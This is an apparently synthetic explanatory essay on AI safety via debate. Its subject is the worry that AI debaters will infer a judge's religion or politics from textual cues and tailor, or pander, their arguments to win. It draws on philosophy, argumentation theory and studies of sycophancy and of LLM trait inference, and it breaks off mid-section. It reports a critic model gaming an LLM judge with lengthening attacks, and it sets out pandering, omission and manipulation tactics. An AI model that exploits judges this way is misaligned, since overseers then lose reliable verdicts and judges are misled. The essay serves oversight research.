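# AI debaters that tailor arguments to a particular judge, and ways to prevent it

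## AI debate and the worry about tailored arguments

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more, or reason better, than their human supervisors. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's choice of winner serves as the training signal for both. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method for tasks too complicated for a person to judge unaided.

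Most experiments since then have used questions whose answers the experimenters already knew. But on moral and political questions, the worry is that a debater might work out the judge's religion, ideology or moral outlook and tailor its arguments to it, so that the verdict depends on who is judging.

### How a debate runs

Here, a debater is an AI system rewarded for persuading the judge that its side is right. The judge is the person or weaker AI model that reads the debate and decides who wins. An LLM judge is a language model that stands in for a human judge. The 2018 protocol has five steps.

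1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may state the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each debater does best by maximizing its own chance of winning.

Irving and his co-authors illustrate debate with a choice of vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bali wins. By design, the exchange skips almost everything one could say about beaches and weather. Strong debaters pick the line of argument they expect to hold up against rebuttal, so one short path through the tree of possible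 arguments is evidence about the whole tree.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story against an equally capable opponent, who needs to find only one flaw in it. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. "AI safety via debate" treated the claim as something to test and reported a small first experiment. An image classifier that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

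Language models later made proper debates possible. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue over questions about long stories that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly with no help, 78% with consultancy, and 88% after a debate. In consultancy, a single AI advisor argues one side with no opponent.

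The same experiments measured persuasiveness by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's side. Since some answers are easier to defend than others, the debaters swapped sides and the experimenters averaged the two results. An average above one half means a debater is more persuasive than its rival. Judges became more accurate when the experimenters selected debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, but less accurate when they did the same for consultants. This is probably the most encouraging result for debate so far, though the debaters could quote the story and the judges had a tool that verified the quotations.

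### Questions with no answer key

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the right answer, so experimenters can measure it only when they know that answer. On a question such as whether a state should permit assisted dying, they can measure each debater's win rate but can't check whether the verdicts are correct. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out that this problem is inherent in debate, because anyone who had an independent source of truth would train the AI on it directly. The essay recommends starting in domains where the experimenters know the answer and working up toward value-laden ones.

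For questions of value, the essay uses reflective equilibrium in place of truth. This is roughly the answer a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in noticing their own biases. According to the essay, people and cultures would probably still disagree under those conditions. Two judges could then reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken, and without either debater having said anything false. In that case, it is hard to say what "lie" the other side should find easy to refute.

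The mathematical theory behind debate does not account for differences between judges. It models the judge as a quick procedure, H, that outputs yes or no. Given a question q, one advisor can establish anything of the form "there is a statement x such that H(q, x) is yes". With an opponent, the form becomes "there is an x such that for every reply y, H(q, x, y) is yes", and more rounds continue the alternation. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play and a suitable H, a debate of reasonable length can settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. The theorem holds H fixed. Competent judges of arithmetic have nearly the same H, but judges of assisted dying do not, and with a different H the same question can have a different winning answer.

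In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) restate the hope that truth has the advantage in debate, replacing truth with belief. They argue that a liar is someone who defends what they believe to be false, whether or not it is false. They found which side each of four models consistently took on 145 moral and contested questions, then had the models debate both for and against their own views. The models won more often when they argued for what they "believed". This gives the hope some meaning on moral questions, but it is reassuring only if the models' opinions are good.

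The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has sketched how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The sketch covers only questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements. It also assumes good human input, since judges' random mistakes should average out over training but systematic ones would not.

### Judges who believe what they want to hear

"AI safety via debate" (2018) had already identified judges' prior beliefs as a problem. Suppose Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob may have a sound rebuttal, but it may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Psychologists call the underlying habit belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's prior beliefs rather than by its logic.

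The paper lists possible remedies. Developers could take a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, or give more weight to people who judge well, since some psychological tests partly predict who is prone to belief bias. They could word the instructions so that judges think about what they know rather than what they believe, train the judges, or avoid questions that people judge badly. More important here, the paper also notes that optimal debaters would probably learn to influence belief bias. This would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise.

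*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* develops the pessimistic case. It suggests that debate may remove biases when judges are above some threshold of ability and magnify them when judges are below it. For example, a judge who gladly accepts statements that reinforce an ethical bias could make the debates more biased. The essay calls the threshold an intuition, and nobody has located it. Neither work says much about the possibility that judges have different biases, in which case a debater would have to work out which biases a judge has before using them.

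### What training on verdicts does to a debater

A language model writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities set by its internal parameters. Reinforcement learning on verdicts samples arguments from the model, shows them to the judge, and converts the judge's decision into a score. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that arguments with above-average scores become more probable and the rest less so, and the cycle repeats many times. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Google DeepMind. One model played both roles, first solving a mathematics problem and then, as critic, attacking the solution. A weaker LLM judge, which the training did not change, voted eight times on each debate. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

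Those numbers don't show why the judge was convinced. In early runs the critic's attacks grew longer until it won almost every debate, because this judge favored long answers, though nobody had told the critic that. Researchers use the term judge hacking for winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of being right. Once the team capped critiques at 150 words or fewer, the judge kept its ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer than when a single system made its case unopposed. So an opponent does help, at least in mathematics and after someone has found and closed the loophole.

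### The worry in five premises

A judge's fondness for long answers stays the same from debate to debate, but values vary from judge to judge, so a debater needs information about the judge to use them. A judge cue is anything the debater can observe that carries information about who is judging, such as a name, a stated religion, or a turn of phrase in a question. The debater's judge model is its estimate of the judge's values and beliefs, whether explicit in its reasoning or implicit in its choice of words. Tailoring means choosing arguments because of the judge model. The term is neutral, since people routinely tailor explanations to their listeners and often should.

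In a hypothetical debate, one debater argues that a state should permit physician-assisted dying, in which a doctor helps a terminally ill patient who asks to die. The judge comes from a pool that is half religious and half secular. The debater has three possible appeals, with these invented chances of winning against an opponent who does not tailor.

| Appeal | Religious judge | Secular judge | Average over the pool |
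|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion, as the judge's faith teaches it | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Personal autonomy | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Evidence on safeguards | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

A debater who knows nothing about the judge does best by arguing about safeguards, which wins 60% of the time, but one who knows the judge's outlook can win 80% of the time by never mentioning them. Even modest confidence about the judge's outlook can make the evidence on safeguards the worse choice. If the debater puts probability *p* on the judge being religious, the compassion appeal wins with probability 0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*, which is more than 0.6 when *p* is more than 0.6.

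The worry as a whole needs five premises.

1. On value questions, the judge's values affect which arguments win. Few would deny this, and *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) supports earlier findings that, in online debates, similarity between speaker and listener on big issues helps to predict the outcome. Prior belief can dominate even on factual questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, planted a true or a false general belief in LLM judges and showed both groups the same debates on science and technology. After debate, one model chose the correct side 93% of the time with the true belief and 8% with the false one. People did better. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, although about half of them had started from a false belief. The debaters knew nothing of any judge's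 beliefs, so none of this was tailoring.

2. A debater can infer those values from judge cues. Tests of how well language models guess a writer's traits from text bear on this directly. Some experimenters have simply handed the judge model over. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, models that read a description of the judge tended to choose the side that suited that judge over the side they had favored themselves.

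3. Arguments tailored to those values win more often than the best untailored argument. The word "best" matters. In the example, tailoring has to beat safeguards at 0.6, and beating a clumsy appeal at 0.3 would prove nothing. If the evidence on safeguards won 85% of debates with everyone, a debater would have no reason to tailor. Persuasion trials that compare personalized with generic messages are the natural test, provided the generic message is a good one.

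4. Training on verdicts strengthens tailoring. This follows fairly directly from the two premises before it, since arguments that win more often become more probable. The form it takes depends on the judges. If one judge decides every training debate, the debater can absorb that judge's tastes without reading any cues. If judges vary and cues reveal them, training rewards a debater who reads the cues and switches appeals.

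5. The opposing debater does not cancel it. Here the case is least settled. An opponent can tell the judge, "You are hearing about your faith because my rival guessed that you have one", and the 2018 authors wanted judges to punish misleading behavior that the other side exposes. Against that, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people AI debates about detective stories in which one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or fallacies. The style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. But they rewrote only the manipulating side's speeches and left the opponent's as they were, so the opponent never answered the manipulation. The biases were also ones that people in general share.

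If all five hold, verdicts on value questions come to depend on who the judge is. The table alone does not show this, because when only one side tailors its arguments, the case for assisted dying wins 80% of the time before either judge. The judge's outlook changes the arguments used but not the result, and the side that tailors wins 20 percentage points more often than it would with safeguards.

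But the opponent can tailor its arguments too. It can talk to the religious judge about the sanctity of life, and to the secular judge about poor or disabled patients who feel pressure to choose death. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its best replies limit the other side's chance of winning to 0.4 before a religious judge and 0.7 before a secular one, whatever that side argues. The likely verdict then depends on the judge. The average win rate is 0.55, which is close enough to even that a developer who watched only the average would see nothing wrong. Some of the gap between 0.4 and 0.7 may be honest disagreement about life and death. We can't tell how much from the verdicts, because the two judges heard different debates. To find out, someone would have to show each judge the other's transcript.

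## Adapting to a listener versus pandering

If the religious judge and the secular judge read each other's transcripts, they would find that the debaters had argued differently to each of them. That difference alone would not prove that the debaters had done anything wrong. A doctor explains a prognosis differently to a colleague than to a frightened patient, and both may come away better informed.

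Accommodation is tailoring that helps the judge understand or weigh relevant reasons. Pandering is tailoring that wins agreement by echoing the judge's values, whether or not those values support the conclusion. The two are hard to tell apart because the same sentence can be either one, depending on what else is true and what the debater left out. Philosophers have argued over this distinction since the fourth century BC, nearly always in relation to human speakers.

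### The doctor and the cook

The classic attack on pandering is in Plato's *Gorgias*, where Socrates questions a famous teacher of rhetoric and the teacher's admirers. Socrates classes rhetoric as a branch of flattery, alongside cookery, which passes itself off as medicine. He says that if a cook and a doctor competed before a jury of boys over which of them understood food, the doctor would starve. He calls cookery flattery because it "aims at the pleasant and ignores the best" and because cooks can't explain why their methods work (W.R.M. Lamb's 1925 translation, on Tufts University's Perseus site).

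A debater trained on verdicts is rewarded for whatever the judge likes, even if nobody intends this, as with Google DeepMind's long-winded critic.

Later in the dialogue, though, Socrates credits medicine with having studied the nature of the person it treats, so Plato doesn't object to knowing the patient. The doctor tailors too, probably more carefully than the cook does, but for a different purpose. This distinction describes the problem well but makes a poor test. The doctor aims at the patient's health, and someone can check later whether the patient got better, whereas the judges of a debate on assisted dying disagree about what a good outcome would be.

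Aristotle's *Rhetoric* makes a similar complaint without relying on a known right answer. Aristotle writes that swaying a judge by anger, envy or pity is like bending a carpenter's ruler before using it. Yet the same work spends several chapters on the characters of the young, the old, the rich and the powerful, so that speakers can fit their speeches to them. One way to reconcile the two is to say that a speaker may choose, from the reasons that bear on a case, the ones this hearer can best take in, but may not impair the hearer's ability to weigh them. The question then concerns the judge's ability to weigh reasons, which an experimenter could at least study, rather than the debater's aim.

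### Whose agreement counts

Another approach is to consider who else would accept the argument. In *The New Rhetoric*, Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca hold that all argument is relative to the audience it addresses, but they still want to tell good arguments from merely effective ones. In a passage quoted in *Perelman’s Universal Audience* (2002), they call an argument persuasive if it is presented as valid only for a particular audience, and convincing if it is presented as able to win over every rational being. They call this wider group the universal audience.

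The distinction between convincing a universal audience and persuading a particular one doesn't reliably separate accommodation from pandering, because the universal audience exists only in the speaker's mind. RhetorClick's *Chaim Perelman* quotes Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca acknowledging that each individual and each culture has its own conception of it. An AI debater's conception of "every rational being" would come from its training text and from the judges who rewarded it, so a debater that had learned to pander to a narrow set of judges might still count its arguments as convincing. The test is of little use unless someone other than the debater runs it on actual people.

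Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2006), in *Strategic Maneuvering*, look at the rules of discussion rather than appealing to an ideal audience. They use "strategic maneuvering" to mean arguers' effort to win while also looking reasonable. Arguers choose which points to raise, frame them for the audience, and pick a style. An earlier paper from the same project, *Delivering The Goods In Critical Discussion* (1998), describes adapting to an audience as quoting arguments the listeners already agree with or appealing to principles they hold. It also describes shadier versions, such as presenting one's own feelings as a widely shared value, or a value judgement as a fact.

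All of this is legitimate until the wish to win leads an arguer to break a rule of critical discussion. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser call such a maneuver "derailed" and treat the traditional fallacies as derailments. They accept that the boundary is often unclear and depends on the setting. In a court, for example, the parties try to convince the adjudicator rather than each other, and special rules settle who carries the burden of proof, what counts as common ground, and which kinds of proof are acceptable.

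AI debate is a form of adjudication, but it has hardly any of the rules that limit how lawyers can appeal to a judge. The 2018 protocol doesn't specify which of a judge's private commitments a debater may treat as shared premises. A lawyer who opened with "as a fellow Baptist, Your Honor" would probably be in trouble. An AI debater that did the equivalent would break no rule, and if it won, training would reinforce the tactic.

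The strongest defense of such appeals is *Saving Persuasion* (2006), by the political theorist Bryan Garsten. It argues that appeals to emotion, religious values and particular identities can draw out people's capacity for good judgement, even though they look like the most dangerous part of rhetoric. Garsten sees two risks in persuasion. Persuaders want to change minds, which tempts them to manipulate, and they have to start from what people already think, which tempts them to pander. Pandering is therefore a separate risk, not a weak form of manipulation. A debater can pander without saying anything false or tricky, by repeating the judge's opinions and attaching a conclusion to them.

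A reviewer of Garsten's *Saving Persuasion* in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2007) complained that rhetoric, as Garsten describes it, is mostly one person talking *to* others. The book's extended example is a series of speeches by Lyndon Johnson, whose audiences could only listen. The objection has some force against AI debate too. A debate adds an opponent who can answer back, but in its basic form the judge only reads.

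### Arguing from premises one does not hold

An AI debater that argues from Catholic teaching is not Catholic, so its argument can be criticized as insincere. The political philosopher John Rawls described an honest way to argue from beliefs one does not hold, which he called reasoning from conjecture. The speaker starts from what they take to be another person's basic beliefs, religious or secular, and tries to show that person that they can accept a conclusion on their own terms. Rawls required the speaker to be sincere, to avoid manipulation, and to say openly that they do not hold the premises themselves.

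Conjecture supplements Rawls's main idea, public reason, under which citizens settle basic political questions with reasons that everyone can share. In *Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls writes that when giving such reasons "we don't view persons as socially situated or otherwise rooted", which comes close to a ban on tailoring. His example is a dispute in Virginia in 1784–85 over establishing the Anglican Church. Patrick Henry defended establishment by arguing that Christian knowledge restrains vice and keeps the peace, not that it is good in itself. James Madison answered largely in the same terms, pointing to colonies that had prospered without an established church. Judges of any faith could have followed that debate. But Rawls did not expect public reason to produce agreement. On abortion, for instance, citizens vote by the ordering of political values they sincerely think most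 reasonable, and their orderings differ.

Schwartzman (2012), in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*, develops the idea further and answers three worries about it: insincerity, cultural imperialism, and the authority of an outsider to say what a tradition implies. Insincerity seems the least serious in a debate, where everyone knows that the debaters argue assigned sides. The worry about authority seems worse, because a language model can produce a fluent account of what Catholic teaching implies about almost anything, and a judge who is an ordinary churchgoer may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

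Philosophers also disagree about whether value-based appeals bypass reason at all. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, discusses the advice to present climate change to conservatives as an opportunity for business innovation. If this framing removes an obstacle that had kept someone from looking at the evidence, and they then respond to the evidence, McKenna thinks their change of mind is rational. A speaker can also manipulate by listing, in a neutral voice, only the true facts that point one way. In the running example, then, the impersonal tone of the evidence on safeguards doesn't show that presenting it is free of manipulation.

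McKenna adds that a speaker can wrong a listener even with good arguments. In an example from the philosopher George Tsai, a father bombards his daughter with sound reasons to choose law school over philosophy, and so crowds out her own deliberation. I think this matters less for a judge, who has agreed to hear arguments about a question that usually doesn't concern the judge's own life.

### A model of audiences that rank values differently

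In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at Liverpool, formally models how verdicts depend on values. Unlike the mathematical theory of debate, his model lets the judge vary. He starts with two people who disagree about raising income tax. One wants social equality and the other wants to reward enterprise. Each can accept that the other has a point without giving way, because they rank the two values differently.

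A value-based argumentation framework has five parts:

1. a set of arguments;
2. a record of which arguments attack which;
3. a set of values;
4. a function that assigns to each argument the value it promotes or defends;
5. a preference relation that ranks the values.

An audience, in this theory, is simply a ranking of the values. An attack does not always succeed. Argument A defeats argument B if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's:

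defeats(A, B) if and only if attacks(A, B) and not valpref(val(B), val(A))

In value-based argumentation, an attack between two arguments that promote the same value always succeeds. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) uses the term "defeat graph" for the attacks that survive a given audience's ranking of values.

The procedure for finding which arguments an audience should accept starts by accepting every argument that nothing defeats and rejecting whatever those arguments defeat. It then sets both groups aside and repeats with the rest until there is nothing left to accept. Bench-Capon shows that this yields exactly one set of accepted arguments for each ranking of values, as long as no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments that promote the same value. An argument is objectively acceptable if it is in that set under every ranking, subjectively acceptable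 if it is in the set under only some rankings, and indefensible if it is in the set under none.

Here is a small framework for assisted dying, with two values, autonomy and life. Assume for the illustration that its factual claims are true.

| Name | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Permit it, because competent dying patients should decide how they die | Autonomy | Protection |
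| Protection | Forbid it, because the law should protect every life, even one its owner wants to end | Life | Choice |
| Pressure | Some patients will ask to die because relatives or bills push them, and that is no free choice | Autonomy | Choice |
| Safeguards | Two independent doctors and a waiting period screen out those requests | None (fact) | Pressure |
| Time | Some patients now kill themselves early, while they still can, and would live longer if they could count on help later | Life | Protection |

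In Bench-Capon's framework, a factual argument defeats any argument it attacks, however the audience ranks its values. Of the two judges, one ranks autonomy first and the other ranks life first. Adding the arguments one at a time gives these results.

| Arguments so far | Autonomy-first judge accepts | Life-first judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Choice, Protection | Choice | Protection |
| plus Pressure | Pressure, Protection | Pressure, Protection |
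| plus Safeguards | Safeguards, Choice | Safeguards, Protection |
| plus Time | Safeguards, Time, Choice | Safeguards, Time, Choice |

At the start, the two judges disagree because they hold different values. Pressure ends the disagreement because it attacks Choice by appealing to autonomy, the value Choice itself rests on, so even the autonomy-first judge has to accept the attack. Safeguards then defeats Pressure, and the judges disagree again. Finally, Time attacks Protection by appealing to the value of life, which Protection also rests on. That attack succeeds with both judges, and Choice becomes objectively acceptable.

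Bench-Capon suggests defeating an argument that every audience accepts by attacking it, or an earlier argument that it depends on, with an argument of the same value. A debater arguing for permission before a judge who puts life first has good reason to look for the Time argument. That is tailoring, but it is hard to see anything wrong with it. The debater also did not need to know anything about the judge. Protection rests on the value of life whoever the judge is, so a debater that simply answered its opponent with an argument of the same value would have found the same reply.

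In the third row, both judges have heard the same four arguments and reasoned correctly, but they still disagree. A verdict that depends on the judge is therefore not by itself evidence of pandering. If two judges still disagree after reading each other's transcripts, the most likely explanation is that they rank the values differently.

The framework also suggests how a debater could pander. It can falsely claim that an argument promotes the judge's favorite value. It can omit an argument. If the debater for permission omits Safeguards, the autonomy-first judge forbids assisted dying, while the life-first judge's verdict stays the same. Or it can influence the judge's ranking of values, by praising the judge for putting life first until the judge stops considering anything else. The framework can't represent this last tactic because it takes the ranking as given. It also gives each argument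 one value and no degree of strength, which real judges would find odd.

Some judges may not have ranked the values at all. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) allows for this by treating an audience as a partial ordering of values. For such a judge, Choice and Protection defeat each other, and the judge could reasonably accept either. A debater's tailoring probably matters most with these judges.

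In an example from Bench-Capon, a single fact determines whether audiences with different values agree. Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin by accident, enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, and uses some of hers. Bench-Capon lays out six arguments, each resting on life or on property. Whether an audience ranks life or property first, it concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it. If Carla is instead a pharmacist who does not need insulin herself, the argument that Hal endangers her life drops out. An audience that puts life first then no longer requires Hal to pay, while one that puts property first still does. A debater who kept the judge from learning whether Carla was diabetic could therefore make the answer seem to depend on the judge's values when it does not, or the reverse.

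### Four tests and some hard cases

The texts above suggest four questions to ask of a tailored argument.

1. Sharing: would the debater accept other judges seeing the argument?
2. Omission: does the argument leave out facts that another judge would hear?
3. Support: does the value it cites support the conclusion?
4. Disclosure: would the judge endorse the method on learning of it?

A debater arguing against assisted dying before a Catholic judge might point out that Church teaching already allows dying patients to refuse burdensome treatment and to take pain relief that may shorten their lives, so forbidding assisted dying does not mean forcing anyone through every possible procedure. The debater chose this argument because the judge is Catholic, and it is sound on Catholic premises. Another debater might give a judge who is a nurse drug doses, complication rates, and an account of which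 symptoms deep sedation can relieve. Both look like accommodation, so a good test for pandering should pass them. It should fail a debater who tells the Catholic judge that a law permitting assisted dying is required by compassion because the judge's faith prizes compassion.

The first two arguments easily pass the sharing test. A secular judge might find the point about Church teaching irrelevant, and a layperson might get lost in the doses, but neither would find anything that embarrassed the debater. This holds only if the test asks whether exposure would embarrass the debater. If it asked whether the argument would also win with other judges, the nurse's clinical detail would fail, and so would most good teaching. Unfortunately, the appeal to compassion passes as well, since a secular judge who read it would probably not object. The test does catch a debater that tells religious judges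 the law should follow faith and tells secular judges that it shouldn't. A developer can test an AI debater directly, without asking what it would accept, by sharing every transcript with every judge and opponent and seeing whether the debater's win rate drops.

The omission test is hard to state precisely. The lay judge never heard the complication rates that the nurse heard, but requiring every judge to hear every fact would make debates unreadable. Safeguards counts only facts that would change some judge's verdict, which is better but still misses some omissions. For example, the debater for permission might tell the Catholic judge that Thomas Aquinas thought human law should not forbid every wrong. That is true, but the same passage of the *Summa Theologiae* gives murder as an example of what the law must forbid, and the debater leaves that out. No other judge would have heard about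 the passage either, since no other judge cares about Aquinas. The test should therefore compare the debater's account with what a well-informed opponent would have told the same judge, rather than with what other judges heard.

The support test comes closest to the definition of pandering, and it is the one that the appeal to compassion fails. The Church commends compassion for the dying but rejects assisted dying as a way of showing it, so the debater is citing a Catholic value for a conclusion the Church rejects. Some Catholics disagree with their Church on this, however. For a judge who does, compassion may be a good reason, and the debater is wrong only to credit it to the faith. Someone therefore has to decide what the judge's values imply, and whether to go by the tradition's doctrine or the judge's own view of it, which is the problem of authority that Schwartzman takes up. The test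 doesn't apply to the argument aimed at the nurse, because clinical detail cites no value. The question there is whether the detail bears on the case or merely flatters the nurse by sounding technical.

The disclosure test, which borrows from Rawls's requirement of openness, is whether the judge would object to learning how and why the debater tailored its argument. A nurse who learned that the debater included doses because she was a nurse would probably be pleased. A Catholic judge might be content with "I don't hold these premises, but you may". The same judge might object strongly to learning that the debater had guessed their religion from the way they phrased a question and picked this argument out of forty because it wins with Catholics. The argument would still be just as sound, though, and rejecting it for that reason would make the judge's decision worse. The test also errs in the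 other direction, since many people know when they are being flattered and don't mind. It measures whether the debater respected the judge, which doesn't determine whether the verdict is sound.

The support and omission tests seem to matter most for protecting verdicts. The sharing and disclosure tests are more useful as warnings, because a developer can run them without first deciding what Catholic teaching implies.

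### Tone without deference

Debaters can adapt their manner as well as their choice of reasons. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on sycophancy in language models, which is their tendency to shift their answers toward the views or identity of the user. The paper argues that common measures of sycophancy confuse two things.

Substantive sycophancy, where the user's view changes the model's own judgement, differs from conversational receptiveness, a term from social psychology for language that signals willingness to engage with an opposing view. Receptive speakers acknowledge the other side, hedge their claims, and stress points of agreement, but they may still disagree completely. If a user likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad, the reply "I can see why you like it, but I think it has serious flaws" is both receptive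 and independent, a combination that Isley and colleagues call receptive independence. The reply "I like it too" is sycophantic without being receptive.

The researchers tested the measures on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, using posts where the top-ranked human comment had said yes. Each reply got a score for "social sycophancy", which counts four features: validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing, and positivity. Replies with higher scores were also more receptive, with a correlation of 0.64. To check that receptiveness was driving the scores, the researchers had a language model rewrite the human comments to be more receptive while keeping the verdict, which it did in 97.9% of cases. The rewrites were 1.5 standard deviations more receptive and scored much higher on the sycophancy measures, although nearly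 all of them still told the user they were wrong.

Then 200 people compared originals with receptive rewrites, five posts each from a pool of 100. They rated the rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to them. The gain was only 0.13 points for model-written replies, probably because those were already fairly receptive. Participants who thought the asker was in the wrong liked the rewrites of human comments just as much, so sympathy with the asker does not explain the result. But these are opinions about whether the asker would listen, and nobody measured whether anyone did.

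Isley and colleagues measured deference by giving models each situation twice, once as the user told it and once as a neutral third-person account. A model scores 1 on a case if it blames the user less when the user tells the story, 0 if it blames the user more, and ½ if its judgement stays the same. A model that ignores who is asking averages ½. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

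Telling Claude and Gemini to be more receptive also made them more deferential, raising Claude's deference from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the model instead wrote its answer first and then called a tool that reworded the answer without changing its judgement, receptiveness rose by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini, and deference hardly changed.

This is good evidence that a speaker can adapt its manner to a listener without adapting its conclusion, at least on moral advice and for one kind of cue. It applies only partly to debaters. A debater is assigned a side, so its conclusion never changes, and even one that pandered heavily would score a perfect ½ on this measure. The comparison for debaters has to be between the reasons they give to different judges. The two-step method seems to transfer better. A debater could choose its arguments before seeing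 any cue about the judge, then adjust only the wording. It could still explain the doses to the nurse in a nurse's terms, but it couldn't choose to argue about doses because she was a nurse.

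## What language models can infer about a judge from text

A debater can tailor its wording or arguments to a judge only if it knows something about the judge. If nobody tells it, it has to infer this from what the judge has written, such as the question, a remark between rounds or the reasons for an earlier verdict. Premise 2 of the worry is that such text is often enough. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which programs guessed the traits of internet forum and Facebook users who weren't acting as judges.

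### How weak cues add up

Suppose the pool of judges in the earlier debate on assisted dying is half religious and half secular. One judge's question calls a grandmother's long life "a blessing" and mentions that the family still meets for lunch on Sundays. Neither remark is strong evidence that the judge is religious. With invented numbers, 9% of religious judges and 6% of secular ones would write the first remark, and 4% and 2%, respectively, would write the second.

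Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each cue should move the debater's guess. Its simplest form uses odds:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a religious judge writes the cue divided by the chance that a secular judge does. Here it is 1.5 for "a blessing" and 2 for Sunday lunch.

| What the debater has seen | Odds, religious to secular | Probability religious | Compassion appeal wins |
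|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cue | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.55 |
| "A blessing" only | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Sunday lunch only | 2 to 1 | 67% | 0.63 |
| Both | 3 to 1 | 75% | 0.68 |

The last column uses the earlier example, where an appeal to compassion, as the judge's faith teaches it, wins 80% of debates before a religious judge and 30% before a secular one. The evidence on safeguards wins 60% before either judge. If the only cue is "a blessing", the debater has no reason to prefer either argument. With both cues, the compassion appeal is clearly better, although the debater will be wrong about one such judge in four.

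Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the cues are independent among religious judges and among secular ones. If people from large, close families tend to write both remarks, whatever their religion, the second remark adds less evidence than its ratio implies, and a debater that multiplies the ratios anyway will be overconfident about the judge's religion.

A language model doesn't have to do this sum explicitly. As it learns to predict text, it picks up many associations between words, topics and kinds of writer, some of them strong. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, used 10,000 posts on X by 1,000 people who had reported their traits in a survey. News and social issues made up 48.7% of the posts by people aged 65 and over, but 15.3% of those by people aged 18 to 24. A single post on such a topic therefore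 multiplies the odds that its writer is in the older group rather than the younger by about 3.2.

Cultural references can be even stronger cues. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) analyzes a short post whose writer complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area" roundabout, a mall that was crowded before Maghrib, and paying 28 for karak and snacks. The roundabout and the mall suggest the Gulf, and the Industrial Area, the price and the karak (a spiced tea) narrow it to Qatar. Maghrib, the Muslim sunset prayer, is also a cue to religion, but a weaker one than it looks, since people in Qatar may mention it just to indicate the time.

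### Guessing a party from forum posts

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful test for politics in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. They showed posts by Americans to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and asked whether the writer was closer to the Republicans or the Democrats. The models had no special training for the task, and they rated their confidence in each guess from 1 to 5.

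The posts came from Debate.org, a site for amateur debates, and Reddit. On Debate.org, 3,511 users had stated their party. The researchers combined each person's arguments in each debate into one text, which gave them 22,265 texts on 23 topics. Reddit doesn't record users' parties, so they picked 2,000 people whose comments had won approval in either r/Conservative or r/democrats and labeled them accordingly. They then collected up to 100 recent comments by each person, dropped those from the two partisan forums, and combined each person's comments in each remaining forum into one text. To check the labels, five of the researchers guessed the party behind 50 comments from the partisan forums. They were right 85% of the time on average, and 92% of the time by majority vote.

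The team scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision and recall. For Republicans, precision is the share of people the model labeled Republican who were Republican, and recall is the share of Republicans the model labeled Republican.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Lee and colleagues calculated it for each party and averaged the two, so random guessing scores about 0.5. When the parties are equal in number and each is mistaken for the other equally often, the score equals the share of correct guesses, so 0.65 means about 65 correct guesses out of 100.

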